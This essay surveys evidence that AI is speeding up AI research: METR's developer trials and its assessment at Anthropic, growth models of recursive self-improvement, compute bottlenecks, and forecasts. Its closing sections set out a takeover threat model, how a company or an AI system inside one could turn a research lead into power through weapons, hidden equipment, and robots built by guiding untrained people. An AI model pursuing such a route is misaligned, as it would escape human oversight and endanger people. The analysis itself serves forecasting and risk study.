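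A fairer comparison would give people and models the same research problems and have the same coding agent run everyone's experiments, so that programming skill did not affect the result. It would also count the computing power each used, because a researcher who wastes fewer experiments can test more ideas. Even this test would not show whether an AI would choose a problem worth a year of a company's effort. OpenAI's data suggest that people still make most of those choices, since high-level planning accounts for very little of what its agents write.

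### Controlled trials

Unlike these tests, a METR trial that ran from February to June 2025 compared the same people working with and without AI. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers felt that it was making them faster.

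The slowdown finding is out of date because the tools have improved greatly since then. But the developers' mistake about their own speed is still relevant, since company surveys rely on the same kind of judgement.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first, and more than 800 tasks. In an update the following February, METR (2026) reported that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. Both intervals included no effect at all. METR called the results unreliable, because developers increasingly refused to work without AI:

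- Some declined to join, since they would have had to do half their tasks the old way. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made this worse.
- Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI.
- One developer finished none of the tasks for which METR had ruled out AI.
- People who ran several agents at once could not easily say how long any one task had taken.

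The people and tasks that gained most from AI were therefore the most likely to be missing from the data, and METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than it measured. One participant said working without AI was like walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

Random assignment is normally the best way to measure a tool's effect, but it works only if people are willing to work without the tool. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, trials with fixed tasks, or trials that assign each developer to use AI for everything or nothing. Assigning AI use by developer would stop people from keeping particular tasks out of the trial, but would make it even harder to recruit the heaviest users. Even a better trial would measure how fast people finish tasks, not how much faster a company's models improve as a result.

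### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR tried to answer that question directly. Its staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyse the data. The resulting *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November.

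The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that this number has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval covers only the uncertainty within METR's preferred analysis. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and a figure of 1.1 would mean only about five weeks of extra progress per year. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that the index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

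METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or to 3. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised this as developing AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's claim is narrower, because it covers only well-specified tasks. Models also score so close to the maximum on many of Anthropic's benchmarks that further gains barely show.

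Including the unreleased models changes the result a lot. The public models alone could fit a single jump when Mythos arrived, followed by progress at the old rate. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), points out that this explanation fails once the unreleased models are included, and that including them raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump could still explain part of it, since a jump at Mythos plus a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fits the data quite well.

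Anthropic's view was close to METR's. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just under 2 in a private version and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

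### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

Models could also improve faster because a company hires more people, buys more chips or discovers a better training method. METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If Anthropic is now improving its models at 1.9 times the old rate, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and the pace without it would be about 1.2 times the old rate. With the estimate that includes all developers, AI's contribution would be only about 0.3.

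METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks that factors other than AI probably helped start it in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life". If METR is right, then, the speed-up comes from people and AI working together. Cotra calculates that doubling the pace of progress in this way would take perhaps a tenfold labour uplift.

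Outsiders have challenged the 80% figure in two ways. Karthik Tadepalli, in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), argues that METR's account gives too little credit to experiment compute, the computing power that researchers use to test ideas. He uses a formula from Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Under this formula, doubling labour alone raises the pace of progress by about 46%, while doubling both labour and compute raises it by 100%. A company whose researchers get faster has a strong incentive to buy them more compute, because otherwise their new ideas would have to wait for it. Tadepalli estimates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50% once the added compute is counted separately.

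His argument depends partly on what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers faster, AI caused some of that growth indirectly. The distinction matters because a government could slow the part of the acceleration that comes from extra compute by limiting chips, which Tadepalli favours.

After METR's findings appeared, the blogger nostalgebraist suggested in the discussion thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that METR may have mistaken a delayed benefit from Anthropic's training methods for the effect of AI assistance. OpenAI's models started to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused this. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic was late to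 use the same training methods on a large scale.

Epoch AI, which produces the original index, has found evidence that fits this explanation. Progress sped up on three of the four measures it examined. The pattern that best fit those three was a one-time jump for reasoning models, followed by a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models. New training methods can evidently double the pace without much help from AI.

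If Anthropic was catching up with a training method, its progress should settle at the new, faster rate, but if AI assistance is responsible, the pace could keep rising as the assistants improve. A year of data from one company is too little to distinguish these explanations well, especially when a few unreleased models influence it so much. METR may have seen evidence that rules out the catch-up explanation, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the 80% figure.

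### How far to trust the assessment

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is sensible, because publishing the best methods for speeding up AI research would help everyone to use them. But while readers can check the benchmark trend, they must trust METR for much of the rest. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even people who had seen all of it could disagree.

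METR disclosed several other weaknesses. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic during this period and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised the redactions. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

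METR's result is more credible because it contradicted what many of the people closest to the question had expected. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not foreseen substantial acceleration and that Greenblatt had predicted a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. The result may still be wrong, but METR is less likely to have simply confirmed its own beliefs.

Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and said in its filing for the listing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. A company about to sell shares gains from appearing to move faster than its rivals, but it also has a legal duty to warn investors of risks, and evidence that AI is speeding up dangerously could attract regulators. METR made its own estimates, but used records that Anthropic kept and an index that Anthropic had adapted.

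Evidence from Anthropic also doesn't establish what is happening across the industry. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so combined growth could speed up just because Anthropic made up more of the total. Similarly, the leading edge of AI can advance faster when a fast-moving company takes the lead, even if no company has accelerated.

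An investigation with the same access at OpenAI or Google DeepMind would show whether other developers have sped up too. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the unredacted report from Anthropic and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena the company for it.

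## Whether the speed-up can sustain itself

METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before. This could be a one-time gain that gives the company a lead, or its pace could keep doubling, which could put it far ahead of every rival. Better AI systems speed up research, which produces still better systems. But faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, and then each improvement takes more work. Progress keeps accelerating only if the first effect outweighs the second.

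If the speed-up sustained itself through better algorithms alone, with the stock of chips fixed, it would be a software intelligence explosion. The more familiar term, recursive self-improvement, has become hard to use in an argument because people mean different things by it. In a July 2026 note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham point out that some people apply it to any feedback from AI into AI research, which already exists, while others reserve it for research that needs no people, or for growth that keeps getting faster.

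### A model of research

Economists often describe research with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995. In the version for AI, A is the level of software, meaning how much a company can get out of a given amount of computing power with its best algorithms, and R is research effort.

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

The growth rate here is proportional, like an interest rate, and θ sets the overall speed. λ measures how much faster software improves when more researchers work at once, and is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

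As long as people do the research, R grows when companies hire. Suppose instead that AI does all of it on a fixed number of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R gives:

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, software improves faster as it gets better. Researchers usually express this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β. If r is below 1, software still improves, but more and more slowly.

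With λ = 1, each doubling of A takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes six months, small differences in r soon matter a great deal:

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a 1,000-fold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 20 months |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| 0.83 | 1.15 | About 10 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | About 27 years |

At r = 2, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 21 months. Real growth can't do this, so some limit outside the equation has to stop it. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, puts that limit between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude above the starting point, so even the low end is a million-fold gain in efficiency.

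Forethought also estimates that software progress would jump to between 2 and 32 times its 2020–2024 pace, with a median of 8, as soon as AI could do all the research. Even if this speed-up faded, it could give a company a long lead. For example, suppose software had been tripling every year and progress suddenly became eight times as fast. At r = 0.7, a value at which the speed-up fades, the first five doublings would take about nine months instead of more than three years.

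### Estimates of r

Nobody can observe λ and β directly. But if software and research effort have both grown at steady rates for years, the effect of extra effort must have exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort.

The best data come from chess. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses the records of Stockfish, a leading chess program whose developers log how much each change improves its play and how many tests they run. *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) looks at language models and measures effort by OpenAI's staff numbers and spending on compute from 2022 to 2025. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which the July note introduced, uses growth rates for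 leading AI companies in general.

| Field | Estimate of r | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15 | Epoch AI |
| Computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical software | Median above 1 in each field, but not statistically significant | Epoch AI |
| Language models at OpenAI | About 0.96 | Calculated from Ho and Whitfill |
| Leading AI companies | About 1 | Cunningham and colleagues |
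| The whole US economy | 0.25 to 0.32 | Epoch AI |

The estimates for software cluster around 1, where a small error changes the conclusion. Even the chess estimate, the most precise, has a margin of error that extends past 1. For the four fields on the second row, Epoch AI had only a single average growth rate and used the number of paper authors to measure research effort.

It is also hard to say whose effort to count. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, a component of most language models that owes a lot to work on computer vision. Counting only language researchers leaves out the people who did that work, and counting only OpenAI's staff leaves out university researchers. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than the companies, so including it would raise r.

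The rate of past software progress is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but also cite a 2026 estimate of ten times. If research effort triples every year, the lower figure would give r = 1, which is borderline, and the higher would give r = 2.1, which would imply an explosion.

Better data would not remove every problem, because the equation was made for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year. In an intelligence explosion, that number would grow by orders of magnitude. Ho and Whitfill note that, taken literally, the equation implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes. In practice, researchers must wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

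The equation also includes the number of AI researchers but not their ability, and any number of copies of GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, would contribute very little. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore models two kinds of gain. Efficiency lets the same chips do more of the work that AI can already do, while capability shrinks the share of research tasks that only people can do. If every task is essential and people must still do a tenth of the work, adding AI researchers can make research at most ten times as fast, and only more capable AI can raise that limit.

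### What a doubled pace implies about researchers

Cotra worked backwards from METR's measurement to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Her starting point is that effective compute is the product of training compute and the efficiency of algorithms, so researchers contribute to only part of its growth. Suppose that better software normally supplies a share s of progress. If total progress doubles while training compute grows as before, software has to provide the whole increase:

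software speed-up = (1 + s) / s = 1 + 1/s

If AI progress has doubled in speed and the whole increase came from software, then software progress is 2.5 times as fast as before, assuming software normally supplies two thirds of progress, or 3 times as fast, assuming it supplies half. Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3, because the doubling is uncertain and AI may not have caused all of it.

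Next she calculates how much labour such a speed-up requires, assuming that labour and experiment compute count equally. Doubling labour alone then makes software progress only √2, or about 1.4, times as fast. Making it 2 to 3 times as fast without extra compute requires a labour uplift of 4 to 9 times, the square of the speed-up.

Finally, Cotra allows for ideas getting harder to find. Companies used to offset this by hiring people and buying chips, which kept progress at its old pace. A faster pace uses up ideas faster, and Anthropic cannot hire fast enough to compensate, so the uplift from AI has to keep rising just to hold the new pace. Cotra guesses that the uplift is about 10 after several months of this, close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff informally report, but she calls her figure very uncertain.

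An uplift of 10 speeds up research far more than having ten times as many staff would. Cotra compares it to a time warp in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside, and doubts that any amount of hiring could have achieved the same.

The answer depends most on the assumption that labour and experiment compute count equally. Other writers weight labour differently, which changes the answer a lot. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, for example, sets the weight of labour to the share of ordinary research budgets spent on it.

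| Weight on labour | Where it comes from | Labour uplift needed for software to advance 2.5 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Research spending in general, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) | 3.7 |
| 0.55 | Greenblatt's formula for software progress | 5.3 |
| 0.5 | Cotra | 6.3 |
| 0.33 | AI companies' spending, in Ho and Whitfill | 16 |

Software's share of progress matters less than the weights. Under Cotra's weights, lowering that share from two thirds to half raises the implied labour uplift from 6.3 to 9. Her starting measurement matters more than either. If software supplies half of progress, METR's plausible extremes for that measurement, 1.3 and 3, imply labour uplifts of 2.6 and 25. The range is so wide that the match between Cotra's 10 and the staff's 12 is weak evidence for either estimate.

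A large labour uplift is also less alarming than it sounds. If doubling the pace took ten times the labour, then labour alone has weak returns, and the next doubling will be much harder. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, writes that a 2x speed-up this year means companies may soon see 4x, then 8x. Under Cotra's assumptions, with software supplying half of normal progress, an overall pace of 4x would take 49 times the labour, and 8x would take 225 times, even before accounting for the growing difficulty of finding ideas. AI systems that replaced researchers entirely might provide that much labour, but a doubling this year is no evidence that they will.

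### Whether experiments will hold research back

AI companies already use most of their research compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research compute this way in 2024 and 10% for the final training of its products. Most of the AI researchers questioned for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* said that the time experiments take to run would limit progress if cognitive labour became abundant. One said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for chips.

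In a software intelligence explosion, a growing number of AI researchers would share a fixed number of chips. The test for acceleration is then stricter, because r multiplied by labour's weight has to exceed 1. Ho and Whitfill put that weight at about one third, since companies spend roughly two thirds of their research money on compute. Multiplying by one third brings all of their estimates of r below 1. With Cotra's equal weights for labour and compute, r would have to exceed 2.

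These weights assume that labour can keep making up for missing compute at the same rate, no matter how lopsided the mix becomes. It may not. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Giving labour L and experiment compute K equal importance, research effort is:

R = (½ L^ρ + ½ K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1 / (1 − ρ)

If σ is below 1, labour and compute are like cooks and ovens, and extra cooks soon have nothing to do. If σ is above 1, enough labour can replace almost any amount of compute. When σ is exactly 1, the formula turns into Cotra's. With compute fixed, extra labour multiplies research effort as follows:

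| σ | With 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 |

The three cases differ enormously at a labour uplift of 1,000, but at an uplift of 10 they are close enough that a company might struggle to tell which one it was in. The absence of a bottleneck so far is therefore only limited evidence that the speed-up can continue. According to Lorica, METR found nothing obvious that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. That is useful evidence for that period, but a limit could still appear once AI did nearly all the work.

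Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the spending of four AI companies. How companies adjust their spending as the prices of researchers and chips change shows how easily they can swap one for the other. In the first version of the calculation, labour replaced compute easily, but it could hardly replace compute at all once they allowed for experiments that must grow along with the largest models.

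Past spending gives some reason to doubt a very low σ. If compute and labour could not replace each other, compute's share of companies' spending should have shrunk as it got cheaper. Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI show spending on compute growing about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. But that pattern would also appear if researchers needed ever larger experiments to learn anything about ever larger models, which would make the bottleneck worse. To decide between these explanations, we would need to know how well results from small experiments carry over to large models.

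Ho and Whitfill propose experiments to find out whether the speed-up can sustain itself. A company could randomly assign researchers different compute budgets and compare how much each group achieves, or check whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. Only a few companies have enough chips to run the largest tests. One reader on the EA Forum replied that it would be better to study what stops AI from doing real research tasks, such as its limited ability to keep learning on the job.

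AI researchers might also work around a shortage of chips by choosing experiments better, stopping bad ones early and using less computing power for each one. The shortage may never be as severe as modelled, because nobody expects companies to stop buying chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. Better AI also earns more money, which pays for more chips. Epoch AI stresses that software and hardware improvements together could produce accelerating growth under much weaker conditions than software improvements alone.

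Hardware supply grows slowly, however, and people can block new data centres. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. An acceleration that needs new data centres would be slower than a purely software one, and governments would have more time to notice it and intervene.

### Training time, data and easy targets

Even a company that can run plenty of experiments has to train each new model, and a large training run can take months. More efficient algorithms let it train a stronger model in the same time or an equally strong one sooner, but the company cannot get the full benefit of both. If progress kept accelerating, training runs would have to keep getting shorter, which would use up part of every efficiency gain. Companies can ease this limit by training an existing model further instead of starting from scratch.

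Some algorithmic progress may also depend on growing compute. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that recent algorithms have improved efficiency by about 2.5-fold a year in the largest training runs but only 1.5-fold in small ones. If the largest runs stopped growing, new algorithms of this kind might soon stop improving efficiency. But the paper suggests that researchers may have looked for algorithms that suit large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. AI researchers with a fixed number of chips would have good reason to look for algorithms that don't depend on larger runs.

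Data could be another limit. Some researchers argue that most of the progress credited to algorithms comes from better training data. Companies may be able to benefit from filtering out bad text only once, but AI systems could help design new exercises for training by trial and error.

AI will probably improve some parts of model training much more than others, which could produce a short spurt of growth. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two necessary processes that each use half of the total computation. If AI nearly eliminates the computation needed for one, the total falls by about half and stays there until someone improves the other. Some tasks also have a natural limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

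A METR experiment from July 2026 shows what such a spurt might look like. It compared the cost of using human labour and AI agents to speed up the training of a small language model. Human labour cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but their progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars. Their results came from a single run on code that people had already worked hard to improve, so a stronger model or a problem that people had worked on less might give different results. Still, the experiment is a reason not to assume that spending ten times as much on agents would bring close to ten times the progress.

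### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues tried to reduce the question to one number a company could measure. They describe AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score also used in METR's Anthropic estimate. Judging by past models, doubling software efficiency raises the index by about 4.5 points. If r is 1, acceleration sustains itself only if those 4.5 points also at least double research effort. By the paper's calculation, each extra point must therefore raise research effort by at least 15%.

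The real figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude Sonnet 3.7, which came out when Anthropic first released its coding agent and the benefits of AI to engineers were still unclear. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold uplift, which is about 9% per point when compounded over 16 points. According to the paper, even this is too high, because the staff probably overestimated the uplift and labour is only one part of research effort.

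An average over more than a year can hide a recent rise. Staff reported a fourfold uplift in March 2026 and, in an informal survey, a twelvefold one in November. If both figures were accurate and labour were the whole of research effort, the return would have passed the threshold of 15% per point as long as the newer models scored less than about seven points higher than the older ones. If labour were only half of research effort, the gap would have to be under four points. Both surveys are too unreliable to establish whether the return passed the threshold, but the calculation shows that the threshold is not far off.

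Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but appears to be getting stronger. In their note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham describe the calculation as "very loose". They do not find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Companies could narrow the uncertainty by publishing how much they spend on researchers, on experiments and on running AI for their own research. OpenAI has disclosed that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026, but it has not disclosed how large the share had become.

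### Research without a clear score

Other sceptics doubt that AI is learning to do the most important parts of research. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that recent gains come mostly from training on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. Benchmarks contain the same sort of task, so scores can rise quickly even if models get no better at deciding what is worth studying.

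He also expects a closed loop of AI researchers to run out of variety, because the agents in a swarm are copies of one trained system and tend to converge on the same ideas. He compares this to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker until only noise remains.

His best evidence is a study from the summer of 2026. Its researchers took questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and asked AI agents to investigate them without seeing the papers. The people who wrote the papers then graded the results. The agents coped with the engineering but failed badly at the research. They ignored feedback and carried on with approaches that had obviously failed.

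Linch draws the opposite conclusion from the same uneven abilities. Models can solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics but cannot yet run a medium-sized internet business, and METR still found that they had sped up AI research a great deal. Linch takes this as a sign that AI research is more like mathematics than business. Much of it does have a clear measure of success, such as how much compute a model needs to reach a given result. The argument depends on METR's judgement that AI caused most of the acceleration.

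The comparison with a microphone applies better to a sealed system than to a company, where experiments give AI agents information that was not in their training and people still choose new directions when the agents get stuck. A fully self-sustaining acceleration would have to continue without those people, so the failures in the NeurIPS study are direct evidence against it. They are weaker evidence against a long period in which people steer and AI does most of the work.

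Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI could improve quickly at algorithms, software and mathematics but slowly at work that is hard to check. It would probably improve faster at hacking than at persuading a minister over several months, because an attempt to break into a computer has a clearer result.

### How forecasts have fared

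Forecasters have so far been better at predicting AI's abilities than at predicting their effect on research. In February 2025 Greenblatt expected the length of tasks that AI can complete to double every two to four months over the following year. *METR Time Horizons* reported a growth rate within that range. But his forecast of how much AI would speed up progress in 2026 now looks too low, although METR's alternative analyses do not quite rule it out.

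His longer-term forecasts can't be checked yet. He gave a 25% chance that by early 2029 AI would be able to do everything needed to run an AI company, and a 50% chance by early 2033. His median guess was that progress would then become about 20 times as fast for some months or years, with algorithms becoming 100,000 to 1 million times as efficient in the first year. If algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, that gain would otherwise take 10 to 13 years. He also gave a 25% chance that research would barely speed up, most likely because AI researchers would be waiting for chips.

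In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong forecasting record) gave 8%. A doubling at Anthropic by October 2026 would be a large step towards that, though METR measured benchmark scores at one company rather than effective compute across the industry.

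Forecasts of full automation have also varied. In February 2026 Thomas Kwa's model, listed in METR's *Notes*, predicted that AI would do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. Three months later Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Neither forecast implies an explosion, because even if AI systems did all of the research, new ideas could become harder to find faster than the systems improved.

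## From a lead in AI to power over the world

An AI company that pulls ahead of its rivals has better software, but no army, territory or factories. To turn that lead into power over the world, the company, its government or an AI system inside the company would first have to use the better AI to design better technology in other fields. It would then need factories to build robots and weapons from those designs, and enough strength to resist anyone who tried to intervene.

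### What a six-month lead is worth

Suppose that a developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival when AI begins to speed up its research. The rival carries on at the old pace for six months, then reaches the same stage and speeds up just as much. In months of progress at the old pace, the lead grows as follows:

| | Leader moves at 2 times the old pace | Leader moves at 10 times the old pace |
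|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6 months | 6 months |
| Six months later, when the rival speeds up too | 12 months | 60 months |
| After a year, if the rival never speeds up | 18 months | 114 months |

Once both have sped up, the gap stays at 12 or 60 months. At the doubled pace METR estimated for Anthropic, a six-month lead therefore equals about a year of normal progress.

A one-year lead is a large commercial advantage, but it is small compared with the technology gaps that have decided wars. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay on superintelligence and military competition, uses the Gulf War to show that a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology can be decisive. Iraq lost even though it had the fourth-largest army in the world. For a six-month lead to become worth 20 years of progress, a developer would have to advance at 40 times the old pace. At 10 times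 the old pace, it would need a two-year lead. Even then, the 20-year lead would be in AI, and weapons might have advanced much less.

The leader also has to keep its methods secret. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that stopping technology from spreading would take a large, coordinated effort. In the LessWrong discussion of the essay, a reader replied that people leak and spy at a human pace, however fast the research moves. If a secret takes three months to leak, the leader will have made 6 months of progress at the old pace by then if its research is twice as fast, and 30 months if it is 10 times as fast. But a rival that hacked in and stole the finished model could close most of the gap at once.

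A government can interrupt a developer more directly. According to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, the US government ordered Anthropic in 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most capable models, and the company disabled them for every customer within hours. The order restricted access to the models, not the development of better ones, but it shows that a state can act quickly against a company that obeys the law.

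### A century of technology in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably cause a "technology explosion". They mean a large and lasting rise in the pace of technological progress, perhaps enough to fit a century's worth into ten years.

Making technology advance 10 times as fast takes far more than 10 times the research. By one estimate, research effort would first have to jump about 21-fold to make up for duplicated work, and then grow by 40% a year instead of the usual 4% to keep up as ideas got harder to find. After a decade, research effort would be about 600 times its starting level.

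In their cautious scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year once it matches that of all human researchers, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. That far exceeds the required increase, even after they raise the requirement from 600-fold to 10,000-fold to allow for equipment shortages and slow experiments.

The margin depends on how well extra thinking can make up for missing equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that it can always do so at the same rate, as Cotra did for AI research. In a footnote, they try another formula, in which researchers gradually run out of work they can do in parallel and have to wait for one experiment to finish before starting the next. They grant that the case for tenfold progress is no longer clear under this formula.

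They also expect progress to be uneven. Mathematics and computer science would speed up most, because researchers in those fields can work by reasoning or simulation, while particle physics and drug development would speed up less. AI's recent solutions to long-open mathematical problems fit this pattern, since a proof needs no laboratory. For a takeover, progress in particular fields matters more than the average, and a century's worth of progress overall might include only a decade's worth in robotics or weapons.

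### Equipment, trials and institutions

Critics of takeover scenarios answer that the physical work of building and testing, rather than a shortage of thinking, is often what holds research up. The F-35 fighter took about 15 years to go from first design to production at scale, and the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford took about ten years to build and fit out. New technology requires precise machinery, particular materials, repeated tests and know-how that people gain only by making it. An AI that needed a new weapon to work the first time would have to test it thoroughly, and would struggle to hide the equipment, materials and skilled people involved.

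The critics also cite historical evidence. The number of academic papers published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about 70 years, without any obvious acceleration in progress. People often make the same discovery independently at around the same time, which suggests that discoveries depend on the right tools and ideas being available rather than on adding researchers.

The growth in papers is less damaging to MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument than it looks, because their calculation already assumes that steady progress takes more and more research. Simultaneous discovery is harder to interpret, because it depends on what researchers were waiting for. A large population of fast AI researchers would probably have a missing idea sooner, but if the field needed a better telescope, somebody would still have to build it. AI might also greatly shorten the design, negotiation and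 delayed decisions that take up part of the years spent on a fighter jet or an aircraft carrier, but it might shorten construction and testing much less.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of that transformation will depend mainly on how fast people and institutions change. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. They don't regard such limits as fixed, and want researchers to work out how to make drug testing faster.

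This is a good reason to expect slow change in hospitals, courts and schools. That slowness offers less protection against a takeover, because a takeover doesn't require most organisations to adopt anything. One army or company that skipped the usual trials might be enough. Armies are cautious too, but a government that fears losing a war can push them and their suppliers to change much faster than usual.

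### Robots and factories

An AI that wanted lasting control without human help would need machines to do the physical work. Today a company that keeps adding machines soon runs out of people to operate them. If robots could operate them instead, factories could build more robots and factories, and output would compound. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this an "industrial explosion".

In *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, Shulman told Patel how an AI might get the first wave of robots built. Companies make only hundreds of thousands of industrial robots a year, and hands are probably the scarcest part. But the world has billions of human hands, and an AI could use a phone and a headset to guide untrained people through the skilled work.

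Most of those robots would come from converted car factories. The car industry makes over 60 million vehicles a year, and Shulman estimated that the same mass would be enough for a billion human-sized robots. (This assumes about 1.5 tonnes per car and 90 kilograms per robot.) He thought that in less than a year the robots could do more physical work than all of humanity, and that their numbers could then double within months.

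Getting enough metal is easier than making the other parts, however. Each robot needs chips and precise motors, and a car factory isn't equipped to make dexterous hands.

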